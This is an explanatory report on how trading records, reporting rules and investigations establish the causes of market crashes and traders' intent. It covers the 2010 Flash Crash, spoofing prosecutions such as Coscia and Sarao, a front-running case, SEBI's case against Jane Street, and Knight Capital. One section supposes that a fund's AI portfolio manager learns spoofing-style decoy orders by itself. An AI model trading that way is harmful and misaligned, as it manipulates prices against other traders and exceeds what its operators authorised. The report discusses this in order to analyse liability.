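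Article 17 lets a supervisor question investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading. If the fund runs the AI manager itself and trades through a broker as an ordinary client, the supervisor can use Article 17 to question the broker about its VWAP program, but not the fund about the AI manager. The public auditor isn't a securities supervisor and cannot use Article 17, so its access would have to come from the law that governs the fund or from the fund's contracts.

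### What has changed by late 2026

The EU has reviewed MiFIR but has so far left the main reporting standards unchanged. ESMA consulted on changes to RTS 22 and RTS 24 but decided in June 2025 not to propose any, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). ESMA concluded that separate amendments would not solve the larger problem that firms often report the same trade under several laws.

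ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), published in July, recommends replacing these overlapping duties with a single framework in which firms report once. According to the law firm Linklaters, the report also proposes some quicker changes, such as requiring firms to correct only three years of faulty reports instead of five. These are all still proposals, and CMS's *ESMA* (2026) notes that the next steps depend on changes to the underlying legislation.

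The UK kept the EU rules when it left, but has moved faster to change them. In August 2026 the FCA published final rules that will cut the transaction report from 65 fields to 52 from 3 April 2028. The shorter report will keep the codes for investment and execution decisions. The FCA estimates that firms spend £493 million a year on these reports and will save more than £100 million.

| | US | EU | UK |
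|---|---|---|---|
| What supervisors receive routinely | Order events and trades | Completed transactions | Completed transactions |
| Deadline | 8:00 a.m. on the next trading day | End of the next working day | End of the next working day |
| Where unexecuted orders are | In the CAT | With firms and venues | With firms and venues |
| Code for the deciding algorithm | Not required | Required if an investment firm's algorithm decides | Required if an investment firm's algorithm decides |
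| Names of individual clients | No longer in the CAT | In transaction reports | In transaction reports |
| Pending reform | SEC takeover of the CAT | Single reporting framework | Shorter report from April 2028 |

The UK will also stop requiring reports on some 7 million instruments that trade only on EU venues, and the FCA has promised not to act against firms that stop reporting early. If the bank's shares traded only in Frankfurt, the FCA would no longer routinely receive a London broker's report of the sale. The FCA plans to rely on sharing data with EU supervisors, which already receive reports of UK firms' trades on EU venues.

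Another UK change will make people, but not algorithms, anonymous in some of the reports that trading venues file. Venues report on behalf of members that have no reporting duty of their own, including many foreign firms, and currently have to identify the individuals behind those firms' decisions. The FCA thinks that collecting this personal data may discourage foreign firms from trading in London. From 2028, when a person at such a firm made the decision, the venue will enter the code NPEX instead of identifying them. It must still identify an algorithm that made the decision, which would include an AI portfolio manager.

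The FCA's new rules could also help when a client uses direct electronic access, which means sending orders straight to the market through its broker's connection. Today the broker reports these trades with a general code, NORE, which indicates that nobody at the broker made the execution decision. A new code, DEAU, will indicate direct electronic access. If the fund's AI manager traded this way, the auditor would at least learn from the broker's report that the orders came from the fund's side.

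The FCA has already cut the usual period for correcting faulty reports from five years to three, but firms must still keep their records for five years. If a firm discovers that it reported the wrong algorithm code four years ago, the error may therefore remain in the regulator's data, and an investigator would have to find the right code in the firm's own records.

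## Have trading records settled what caused market crashes?

Trading records have established the order of events in several crashes, sometimes to the millisecond, but researchers still disagree about the causes. The best-studied case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost roughly 1,000 points in about four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them over the next fifteen. No news explained either move. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within about four minutes, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin recount in *The Flash Crash* (2016).

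### How investigators found a large seller

Two agencies investigated because the crash affected both shares and futures. The SEC oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts that let investors bet on a later price or protect themselves against it. The most important future that day was the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000.

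The CFTC's job was easier because the E-mini trades on a single exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which gives the CFTC a record of every trade with the buyer's and seller's accounts. Shares trade on many venues, and without the CAT, regulators had to "cobble together disparate data", according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). The staff also interviewed market participants, according to an SEC statement (2010).

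The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. The 151-page report found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism and left six working hypotheses open, according to Compliance Week. About 250 firms traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., and the agencies' staff looked most closely at those with the largest positions. One firm stood out because it sold but did not buy between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

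The final report on the crash of 6 May 2010 came out almost five months later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It found that prices were already volatile and buyers scarce when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned against a fall. Researchers later identified the company as Waddell & Reed.

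The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 in a minute, it tries to sell 5,400, although no new investor has arrived to buy them. The program sells fastest when volume is high, even when volume is high because traders are trying to get rid of what they have just bought.

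By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the E-mini's order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the fall.

The official explanation therefore combines a large sale with a market that was short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit", but he also wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the sale sent the markets into shock. The size of the sale cannot be the whole explanation, because the seller singled out in the preliminary report was still selling at 2:51, several minutes into the recovery.

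### What the account records showed

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed study of who traded what. It uses the CME's records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their analysis. That is partly why the study and the report agree, so neither independently confirms the other.

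The accounts carried no labels such as "market maker", so the researchers sorted them by behaviour. Intermediaries were accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any moment. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, have an end-of-day net position that averaged no more than 5% of its volume, and stay close to that position during the day. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. They classed accounts that finished a day with a large net purchase or sale as Fundamental Buyers or Fundamental Sellers.

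The 16 High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. These two groups of intermediaries could not have bought that many. Other traders bought most of them, and many of those traders were probably selling shares at the same time.

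Kirilenko and colleagues also asked whether the fast traders behaved differently as prices collapsed. They measured, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price changed. During the crash, this relationship was the same as on the previous three days for the High Frequency Traders, but it changed for the Market Makers.

Despite that finding, high-frequency traders may have contributed to the crash. Shortly before the halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply at the same time. A program that sells whenever its holdings grow too large does little harm on an ordinary day because others buy, but it can push the price down a long way when there are almost no bids. In *The Flash Crash*, an earlier draft of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made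 it worse. The later version avoids drawing causal conclusions from its measurements of holdings and prices because each influences the other.

The data were also limited to completed trades, which matters for a crash caused by a lack of buyers. If a trader cancelled every bid at 2:44 and stayed out of the market, the data would not show it, even if that withdrawal did more damage than another trader's sales.

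### What the order book added

Aldrich and colleagues filled part of this gap with millisecond records of the E-mini's order book, including bids and offers that never traded. They compared these with records of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on stock exchanges.

The order book contained an unusually large number of offers to sell in the hour before the crash, but they were well above the market price. US authorities had argued that such offers helped to cause the crash, and they blamed many of them on Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom they prosecuted for spoofing. To test the idea, Aldrich and colleagues estimated this equation on 34 trading days:

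r(t) = a + b × d(t − 1) + error

Here r is the price change over five seconds, and d is the excess of sell orders over buy orders in the previous five seconds. d is measured in units of 2,400 contracts, the typical size of Sarao's layered orders. The coefficient b measures how far the price moves after one such unit appears. At the relevant price levels, b was −0.0135 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of 1%). The market fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt, roughly 37,000 times the size of that effect. Without the day of the crash in the sample, the effect was not statistically significant.

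This makes it unlikely that the offers pushed the price down directly. But the estimate is an average over mostly ordinary days, and the offers might have mattered more in a market that was already fragile. Aldrich and colleagues accept that some programs may have watched these distant orders, and that nobody can now rule out that the orders scared off other traders.

They favoured the official explanation and built a simulation to show how it could work. In it, ordinary traders place orders on both sides of the market. Two fast traders follow price moves, so after a fall of at least two price steps they sell to every bidder at the best price. A run counts as a crash if the price moves more than 5% within about a minute. When ordinary traders took 80% of the turns, none of 100 runs crashed, and adding selling modelled on Waddell & Reed's program raised the number to two. When ordinary traders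 took half the turns, 53 runs crashed without the extra selling and 68 with it.

The simulation fits the official account, though it gives the large sale a smaller role than the word "trigger" implies. The departure of ordinary traders was the main cause of the simulated crashes, and when only half of them took part, most runs crashed without a large sale. The fast traders' rule is also an assumption, which Aldrich and colleagues call stylised and do not present as a description of any real program. The simulation can therefore show that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operated on 6 May.

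Their records also showed reporting delays that nobody had been looking for. Almost a fifth of SPY trading that day took place away from the exchanges, and firms had up to 90 seconds to report those trades before they had to mark them as late. From 2:42:45, some reports arrived increasingly late. Old, higher prices mixed with current ones in the public feed, so the price seemed to jump up and down. The gap between the highest and lowest reported price exceeded 50 cents in 878 quarter-second intervals that day, compared with at most one on the other days in the sample.

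Aldrich and colleagues offer two readings of the reporting delays. They may have been a symptom of the crash, if traders were too busy to report on time, or a cause of it, if the programs that normally supply bids received contradictory prices and withdrew until the confusion cleared. To choose between these readings, an investigator would need to know which price feeds each program used and under what conditions it stopped trading, and no public record contains either.

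### A break between markets

Another explanation concerns arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling an equivalent where it is more expensive. An arbitrageur who buys E-minis from a large seller and sells SPY shares in effect connects that seller to buyers on the stock exchanges. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, summarises work with Bart Yueshen arguing that this connection failed on 6 May, so the seller could sell only to buyers on its own exchange, and there were too few of them.

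Menkveld and Yueshen used order-book data and Waddell & Reed's records of its sale. They found that the prices of the E-mini and SPY, which track the same index, drifted apart shortly before the crash. Prices also drifted apart across trading venues for the 31 shares that fell hardest. 3M's price on the BATS exchange, for example, moved away from its price on other exchanges just before the steepest drop. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices separated first were also the first to crash.

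That ordering is good evidence for their explanation, but a shortage of buyers that reached some shares earlier than others could have produced both the gaps and the crashes. They call the evidence "suggestive" in the abstract of their published paper, also called *The Flash Crash*.

Aldrich and colleagues checked whether traders on Nasdaq, in New Jersey, had stopped reacting to prices in Chicago. On a normal day, orders for SPY on Nasdaq change 7 to 8 milliseconds after the E-mini price moves in Chicago, which is close to the time a signal needs to travel between the two markets. This response continued until the halt at 2:45:28, about a minute after Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the arbitrage failed, so traders were still reacting to Chicago prices while the gap stayed open. After the halt, the response disappeared until about 2:55.

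Aldrich and colleagues suggest that nobody closed the gap between E-mini and SPY prices because arbitrageurs had reached their position limits. Buying E-minis and selling SPY would have looked profitable, but each such trade added to a firm's positions on both exchanges, and the firms that guarantee traders' obligations cap those positions. The explanation is plausible, but market data cannot confirm it, because a trader who has hit a limit looks the same in the data as one who has decided to wait.

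### What the order of events can rule out

All these studies agree that a fund company sold a very large number of futures, that bids became scarce and that prices recovered after the halt. They disagree mostly about how much each event contributed. The table combines the times from the official report and the later research.

| Time, p.m. Eastern | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell |
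| About 2:42 | The steep fall in the E-mini begins |
| 2:42:45 | Late reports of SPY trades start to distort the public price feed |
| 2:44:27 | Arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY breaks down |
| 2:45:28 | The CME stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| About 2:45:48 | The market turns upward, in Aldrich and colleagues' reading |
| 2:46:18 | Late SPY reports start to carry a warning label |
| About 2:53:30 | Prices in the two markets line up again |

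The order of events rules out some explanations. Arbitrage broke down more than two minutes after the steep fall began, so the breakdown may have deepened the fall but cannot have started it. The labels on late reports appeared about half a minute after the market had turned, so they cannot have started the recovery. The late reports also paused for a few seconds at about the moment of the turn, and that pause might have helped the recovery.

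The start of the fall is harder to use. The late reports began at 2:42:45, but the fall's starting time is only approximate because it depends on how steep a decline has to be to count, and better clocks would not change that.

Trading records can settle some factual disputes. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company never sent orders that would trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues point out that Menkveld and Yueshen found about half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. This matters because market sell orders use up bids, which were already scarce.

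### Attempts that leave no mark on the order book

Even a complete history of the order book omits failed attempts to trade or cancel. Suppose a trading firm offers 5,000 of a bank's shares at $50.02, and bad news for the bank's competitors suddenly makes the bank worth more. Two fast firms try to buy the shares while the first firm tries to cancel its offer. One buyer's order arrives a few millionths of a second before the other two messages and takes all 5,000 shares. The order book records only that trade, because the second buyer's order and the cancellation arrive too late to have any effect.

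In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill identified races between trading firms using London Stock Exchange message data, which include every request firms sent to the exchange and every reply, including rejections. In about nine weeks of data from 2015, the average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of trading volume.

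Researchers can use these data to test ideas that trade records support only indirectly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that E-mini prices tended to rise just after High Frequency Traders bought, and took this as consistent with fast firms picking off out-of-date offers. With failed messages, a researcher can see the owner of such an offer trying to withdraw it too late. The messages do not contain the signal that started the race. If several firms act within ten millionths of a second, they have probably seen the same news or price change, but the researcher has to infer which one.

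### Two later episodes

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 basis points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no news to account for it. Five US authorities, including the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC, examined trading in the bonds and in bond futures. Their *Joint Staff Report* (2015) found that the order book had thinned before the sharpest moves, but it identified no single cause.

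Kirilenko and colleagues note that the report sorted accounts by the kind of organisation behind them, whereas their own study sorted accounts by trading behaviour. The choice affects findings about what high-frequency traders did, because a bank may run a very fast trading desk, which could count as a bank under the first method and a high-frequency trader under the second. Two investigators with identical records could therefore give different answers and both be correct.

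In January 2021, the share price of the video game retailer GameStop rose many times over as small investors bought in. A popular explanation was a short squeeze. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price rises instead, they may have to buy them back at a loss, which raises the price further.

SEC staff examined this explanation in their *Staff Report on Equity and Options Market Structure Conditions in Early 2021* (2021). Data from the CAT, which was still being phased in, helped them count the accounts trading each day, which rose from under 10,000 at the start of January to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. The staff also compared purchases by large short sellers with all other purchases. The short sellers' purchases were a small part of the total, and the price stayed high after their buying should have stopped affecting it. The staff concluded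 that enthusiasm for the shares had kept the price up for weeks.

The first part of that conclusion rests on measurement and the second on elimination, since the CAT records purchases but not the reasons for them. The records showed that a well-known explanation was at best incomplete. That is more than trading records showed for the Treasury market, but they could not show why 900,000 accounts traded the shares.

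### From a sequence to a cause

An event caused a crash if, without it, the crash would have been smaller or would not have happened. Trading records cover only what did happen. To study the Flash Crash, Aldrich and colleagues chose 9 August 2011 for comparison, when the CME handled more messages than on any other day. Markets were under comparable stress and prices followed a similar path, but trading stayed orderly. The comparison suggests that heavy message traffic and nervous investors were not enough to cause a crash. It cannot show that the fund company's sale made the difference, because the two days differed in many other ways and traders had had fifteen months since the crash to change their programs.

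A better comparison would rerun 6 May without the sale. That would require the programs active that day, their settings and position limits, and the data they received. Analysts have none of these, as Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge. Nor can analysts recreate the human traders' decisions. Faster reporting and more precise timestamps would not supply the missing information.

The cause was much clearer for the selling on 2 May 2022, because Citigroup's own records showed that it came from a typing error in a basket order. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined the firm alongside the FCA in 2024, also found that staff took too long to escalate internal alerts.

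The authority could even conclude that a control rejecting the entire basket would have kept all of it out of the market. To reach that conclusion, it needed to know only what the order was and how the firm's controls worked. It is harder to determine how much of that day's fall in European shares the order caused, because that depends on how every other trader responded.

The auditor of the bank sale can likewise settle only part of the question. The fund's sale cannot have caused any fall in the bank's shares that came before the fund's first orders, or news of them, reached the market. How much of the later fall it caused will remain an estimate, because the auditor cannot examine the other traders' programs. The AI manager's decision to sell at 10:14 is easier to investigate, provided that the fund kept the manager's inputs, settings and software, because nobody could assemble that material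 for the whole market after the crash of 6 May 2010.

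## Can trading records prove what a trader or algorithm was meant to do?

Trading records can make a purpose look very likely, but in the best-known US cases prosecutors and regulators also relied on messages, design documents or testimony. What they had to prove depended on the offence.

US futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Suppose two traders each offer 100,000 of a bank's shares and cancel two seconds later. One wanted to sell but changed their mind after seeing good news about the bank, and the other never wanted to sell. Their order records are identical, even though only the second trader was spoofing.

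Front-running means trading ahead of someone else's large, non-public order to profit when that order moves the price. An investigator has to show that the trader knew the large order was coming and had no right to use that knowledge. The investigator doesn't have to prove that the trader planned to cancel their own orders, because a front-runner's orders are genuine.

### A front-running case that began with the trades

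From 2016 to 2022 Alan Williams, a retired financial professional in Oregon, traded ahead of the asset manager TIAA-CREF. Lawrence Billimek, a trader there, told him what the firm was about to buy or sell. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) sets out several days of this trading minute by minute. On 8 July 2022 Williams went through the same routine three times in the shares of one drinks company, starting with this round:

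| Time, a.m. Eastern | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:58–9:59 | Williams exchanges texts with a prepaid phone |
| 10:00–10:32 | Williams buys 69,000 shares |
| 10:19–10:33 | More texts |
| 10:35–10:43 | The asset manager's funds buy at least 64,343 shares |
| 10:43 | More texts, and Williams sells all 69,000 shares |

He made about $169,900 on the shares that day. The SEC counted 1,697 cases over six years in which he opened a position before the funds traded in the same direction and closed it after they traded, all on the same day. Of the money he put into trades that overlapped with theirs, 97% went into profitable ones. Before the scheme began, that share had ranged from under 20% to over 70% a month.

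The SEC (2022) credited analysis of the CAT with uncovering the trading. The CAT cannot have been the only source, because brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020, when the scheme was almost four years old.

The SEC put the odds of such an overlap arising by chance at less than one in a trillion. That rules out luck, but it does not show how Williams knew about the funds' orders. Some traders detect a large buyer from its early child orders and trade alongside it without inside information. Williams often bought before the funds did, which makes this explanation unlikely, but nothing in the trades identified Billimek as his source.

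The link to Billimek came from phones and payments. Until April 2022, Williams exchanged texts with a prepaid phone that preceded the one in the table. Its account was opened on 30 August 2016, shortly before the scheme began. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, it sent 1,465 texts, all but five to Williams. Someone using a Google account associated with Billimek had searched for the phone's brand 22 times. The phone in the table replaced it in April 2022, and that autumn the new phone was regularly in about the same place as the phone registered in Billimek's name. Williams had also sent at least $540,000 to Billimek's bank account. In *Insider At Major Financial Services Organization And Retired Financial Professional Charged*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put the total in the millions and alleged that Billimek had described some of the transfers as gifts.

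Both men pleaded guilty in 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Insider Trader Gets Jail as SEC Reviews Tool That Caught Him*, 2025). The judge sentenced Billimek to 70 months in prison and Williams, who had cooperated against him, to one year (Lee, *Cooperator Gets 1 Year in Jail in TIAA-CREF Insider Trading Case*, 2025).

The hypothetical fund could be a victim of the same scheme. If someone kept selling shares just before the AI manager did, the CAT might show the pattern. To find the leak, an investigator would need the fund's own records of which people and systems could see an order before it went out.

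### What the programmer added in the Coscia case

In 2011, Michael Coscia traded futures with two programs he had commissioned. In one cycle in copper futures, he offered five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong, and another trader bought his five contracts. The program then reversed the process, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and offering 184 at falling prices. It bought the five and cancelled the sell orders. The cycle took about two thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

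Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the opinion that upheld his conviction, reviewed the order statistics from the trial:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
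| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The strongest evidence in these figures is the difference between Coscia's small and large orders. In the same market and the same weeks, his small orders often traded and his large ones almost never did. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with a single cancellation rate. A high cancellation rate alone would prove little, since Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders.

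Coscia replied that his large orders were real and that anyone could have traded with them. Thousands of trades did result. When investigators had asked him earlier why the program cancelled large orders that were at risk of trading but not small ones, he said, "That's just how it was programmed."

Jeremiah Park, who wrote Coscia's program, testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when part of a large order traded, or when the small orders had traded in full. These rules make little sense for someone who wants to sell 184 contracts. Such a seller would welcome a partial sale and would have no reason to withdraw the remaining contracts because a purchase of five had gone through.

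The appeal court held that the cancellation rules clearly indicated an intent to cancel and that the trading record supported this. It added that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing, but that the evidence together was enough for the jury. White, Preiserowicz and colleagues (2017), lawyers who advise investment funds, concluded that the decision may not support a conviction on statistics alone. That seems right, because the court had to decide only whether a rational jury could convict on all the evidence presented.

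The court also explained why ordinary conditional orders are legal. A fill-or-kill order, for example, cancels itself unless it trades in full immediately. The trader who sends it hopes it will trade, whereas Coscia intended from the start to cancel his large orders.

### Sarao's emails and the programmer's acquittal

In June 2009, Navinder Sarao, the London trader whose offers researchers tested as a possible cause of the 2010 crash, emailed a software company about the program he would use. He asked for "a cancel if close function", which would cancel an order if the market price approached it. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent LaBerta (2015), quotes the emails.

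Sarao's main program typically placed five sell orders at different prices above the best offer. Whenever the market moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, to keep them from being filled. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted switching the program on about 3,653 times and using it to place about 19,888 orders.

Coscia's large orders rarely lasted a second, but Sarao's could last much longer. On 10 March 2014 he placed five orders to sell 300 contracts each, worth about $140 million in total, and cancelled them 86 minutes later. A surveillance rule that flagged only very short-lived orders would have missed them. The orders also stayed away from the market price, which was a better clue.

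One of Sarao's brokers also recorded which program had placed each order. Sarao used the automated program for over 99% of the orders in these moving blocks and rarely for anything else. The identifiers separated the suspect orders from his other trading and undercut his claim to the exchanges that he cancelled orders by hand. A program identifier can be useful evidence of purpose when a trader keeps one program for one job. It would be less useful if an AI manager placed all of a fund's orders under one code.

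Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud for a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014, and to spoofing only for his orders of 10 March 2014. His admission that he had intended to cancel the orders is direct evidence of his intent, which no order record contains, though defendants who plead guilty also have reasons to agree with prosecutors.

Prosecutors then charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, had built another program for Sarao. The program's "Back-of-Book" function exploited an exchange rule that moves an order to the back of the queue at its price when its size increases. The function kept reducing Sarao's order by one contract and increasing it again, so that other traders' orders stayed ahead of his. If any part of the order traded, the function cancelled the rest.

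The documents looked bad for Thakkar. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2018) quotes a contract he prepared, with a note that the client "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders. Sarao had also asked that the function respond only to larger orders, because constant changes of one contract had started "to look a little strange".

At the trial in April 2019, Sarao testified for the prosecution but conceded that he and Thakkar had never agreed to spoof the market, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019). The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy. Thakkar's lawyers argued that the program had lawful uses, such as imitating fill-and-kill orders on exchanges that did not offer them. The jury deadlocked on the remaining charges, ten to two in favour of acquittal, Bloomberg Law reports.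 Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

The CFTC had more success against the company. Edge accepted a court order that found it had knowingly helped Sarao to spoof, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020). It paid $72,600, and the order barred it from programming for traders in CFTC-regulated markets for two years. But this was a settlement, so no court tested the finding at trial. The CFTC also agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar personally, as Rosen (2020) reports in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*.

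Coscia's and Sarao's programs both cancelled a large order as soon as part of it traded. This feature helped to convict Coscia, who had asked for it and used it, but it was not enough to convict Thakkar, who had built it for Sarao. Design documents can show clearly what a program does, but the same document may be much stronger evidence of one person's purpose than of another's.

### Manipulation or arbitrage in India?

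In an interim order of 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI barred the firm from the market and impounded ₹48.4 billion (about $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains.

Its main example was 17 January 2024. That morning Jane Street bought about ₹44 billion of the index's shares and related futures. It also used options, contracts whose value depended on the index, to make a bet about seven times as large that the index would fall. Later that day it sold the shares and futures. By SEBI's calculation, it lost about ₹0.6 billion on them and made ₹7.3 billion on the options.

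SEBI says that the purchases propped up the index while Jane Street placed its bet at good prices, and that the later sales pushed the index down. Jane Street calls its trading ordinary index arbitrage. If options imply a higher level for the index than the share prices do, an arbitrageur sells the index through options and buys the shares, which narrows the gap.

Both explanations fit the morning's purchases, but arbitrage explains the sizes less well. The two sides of a pure arbitrage should roughly balance, and most of Jane Street's options bet had no matching shares. This is SEBI's strongest point, but it is not conclusive. A firm that thinks options are overpriced may sell more of them than it can hedge, and taking a large risk is not manipulation. SEBI also relied on a warning that the National Stock Exchange sent Jane Street in February 2025, and said that similar trading continued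 afterwards. The warning is relevant to what the firm knew after receiving it, but cannot show what the firm intended a year earlier.

Jane Street placed the money in escrow, and SEBI lifted the trading ban later in July 2025. In September, Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. SEBI's interim order contains allegations and preliminary findings, not a final judgment.

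Internal documents could help here, as they did with Coscia. A model that compared option prices with share prices and sized the trades from the difference would support Jane Street's account. A calculation of how far Jane Street's share purchases would lift the index, and how much its options would gain as a result, would support SEBI's.

### When nobody wrote the strategy

Suppose the fund's AI manager places its own orders and is instructed to get good prices. During training or live trading, it learns that shares become cheaper after it offers a large quantity and then cancels the offer. Its order records might look like Coscia's, but nobody asked for a decoy, and no programmer could testify to building one.

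Investigators would have to look at how people set up and oversaw the system. They could examine the goal staff set, the limits they wrote into the system prompt, the results of pre-launch tests and the response to any alerts. If staff saw in a test that the manager cancelled nearly all its large offers and they launched it anyway, the test report could be evidence of intent, as Park's testimony was in Coscia's case. The manager's own written reasoning might also be evidence, though how much weight it deserves is a separate problem.

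The law already has standards of fault below intent. The SEC alleged that Billimek and Williams knew, consciously avoided knowing or were reckless in not knowing the relevant facts, and it added claims that require only negligence. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, applied a similar scale to AI in a speech at Yale Law School in February 2024. He said that designing a model to manipulate a market is fraud in the usual sense. For predictable harm, he said the question is whether the people who deployed the model knowingly or recklessly disregarded the risk. He left truly unpredictable harm largely to the courts.

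It may be hard to prove even that a person knew enough to be liable. Hartman explains in *Will "Aiding and Abetting" Claims Extend the Net of Spoofing Liability?* that under US law, someone who helps with a crime is guilty of aiding it only if they knew about it early enough to walk away. One court rejected claims against futures exchanges because general knowledge of high-frequency trading did not amount to knowledge of particular violations. By the same logic, a fund's staff would not be guilty of helping a spoofer merely because they had read that trading systems can learn to spoof.

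A regulator could avoid the question of purpose by charging a failure to supervise. In 2016 the CFTC brought such a case against the broker Advantage Futures, which had not promptly or thoroughly investigated trading that exchanges had identified as possible spoofing. This approach suits learned strategies well because alerts and the firm's responses to them leave records. But proving poor supervision does not prove that anyone manipulated the market, and a firm that supervised its system well could escape liability even if the system had cost other traders money. The CFTC's supervision rule also applies only to firms registered with the agency, and a public fund may not be registered.

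In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed that courts apply tests of intent and causation on a sliding scale, keeping the usual tests where people supervise a transparent system and relaxing them where a system acts alone or nobody can explain its decisions. This would discourage firms from handing control to a system they do not understand. It might also encourage them to add a person who approves every order without checking it properly, so courts would have to look at what that person knew and could change.

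Another option is to judge trading by its effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation lets supervisors treat an order as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. Supervisors do not have to prove intent, so it matters less whether a person or a learning system devised the strategy. But an honest large order can also mislead people if the trader later cancels it. When Coscia complained that the US law encouraged arbitrary enforcement, the appeal court answered that the need to prove intent limited whom prosecutors could charge. A rule based only on effects would lose that protection. The EU exception for legitimate reasons keeps some of it, but also makes purpose relevant again, because the firm would have to explain why its AI manager placed the order.

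If an approach depends on what staff knew, investigators must also establish which system that knowledge concerned. An alert in March about suspicious cancellations is strong evidence against a fund that was still running the same system in April, but much weaker evidence if the fund had replaced the model and rewritten the prompt in between. An investigator could not tell from the orders alone whether the fund had made those changes.

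## How can an auditor tell which version made a decision?

An auditor can tell which version made a decision only if the firm recorded, at the time, what was running. Approvals and release notes show what staff meant to run, and two US cases show how far that can differ from what ran.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after its order router malfunctioned for 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the malfunction began with one of eight servers.

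Starting on 27 July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran its router, the program that split parent orders into child orders. A technician missed the eighth server, which still had an old function called Power Peg that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On seven servers the flag started the new function, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer stopped when it had filled an order, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted executed shares and had not retested the rest of the function. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

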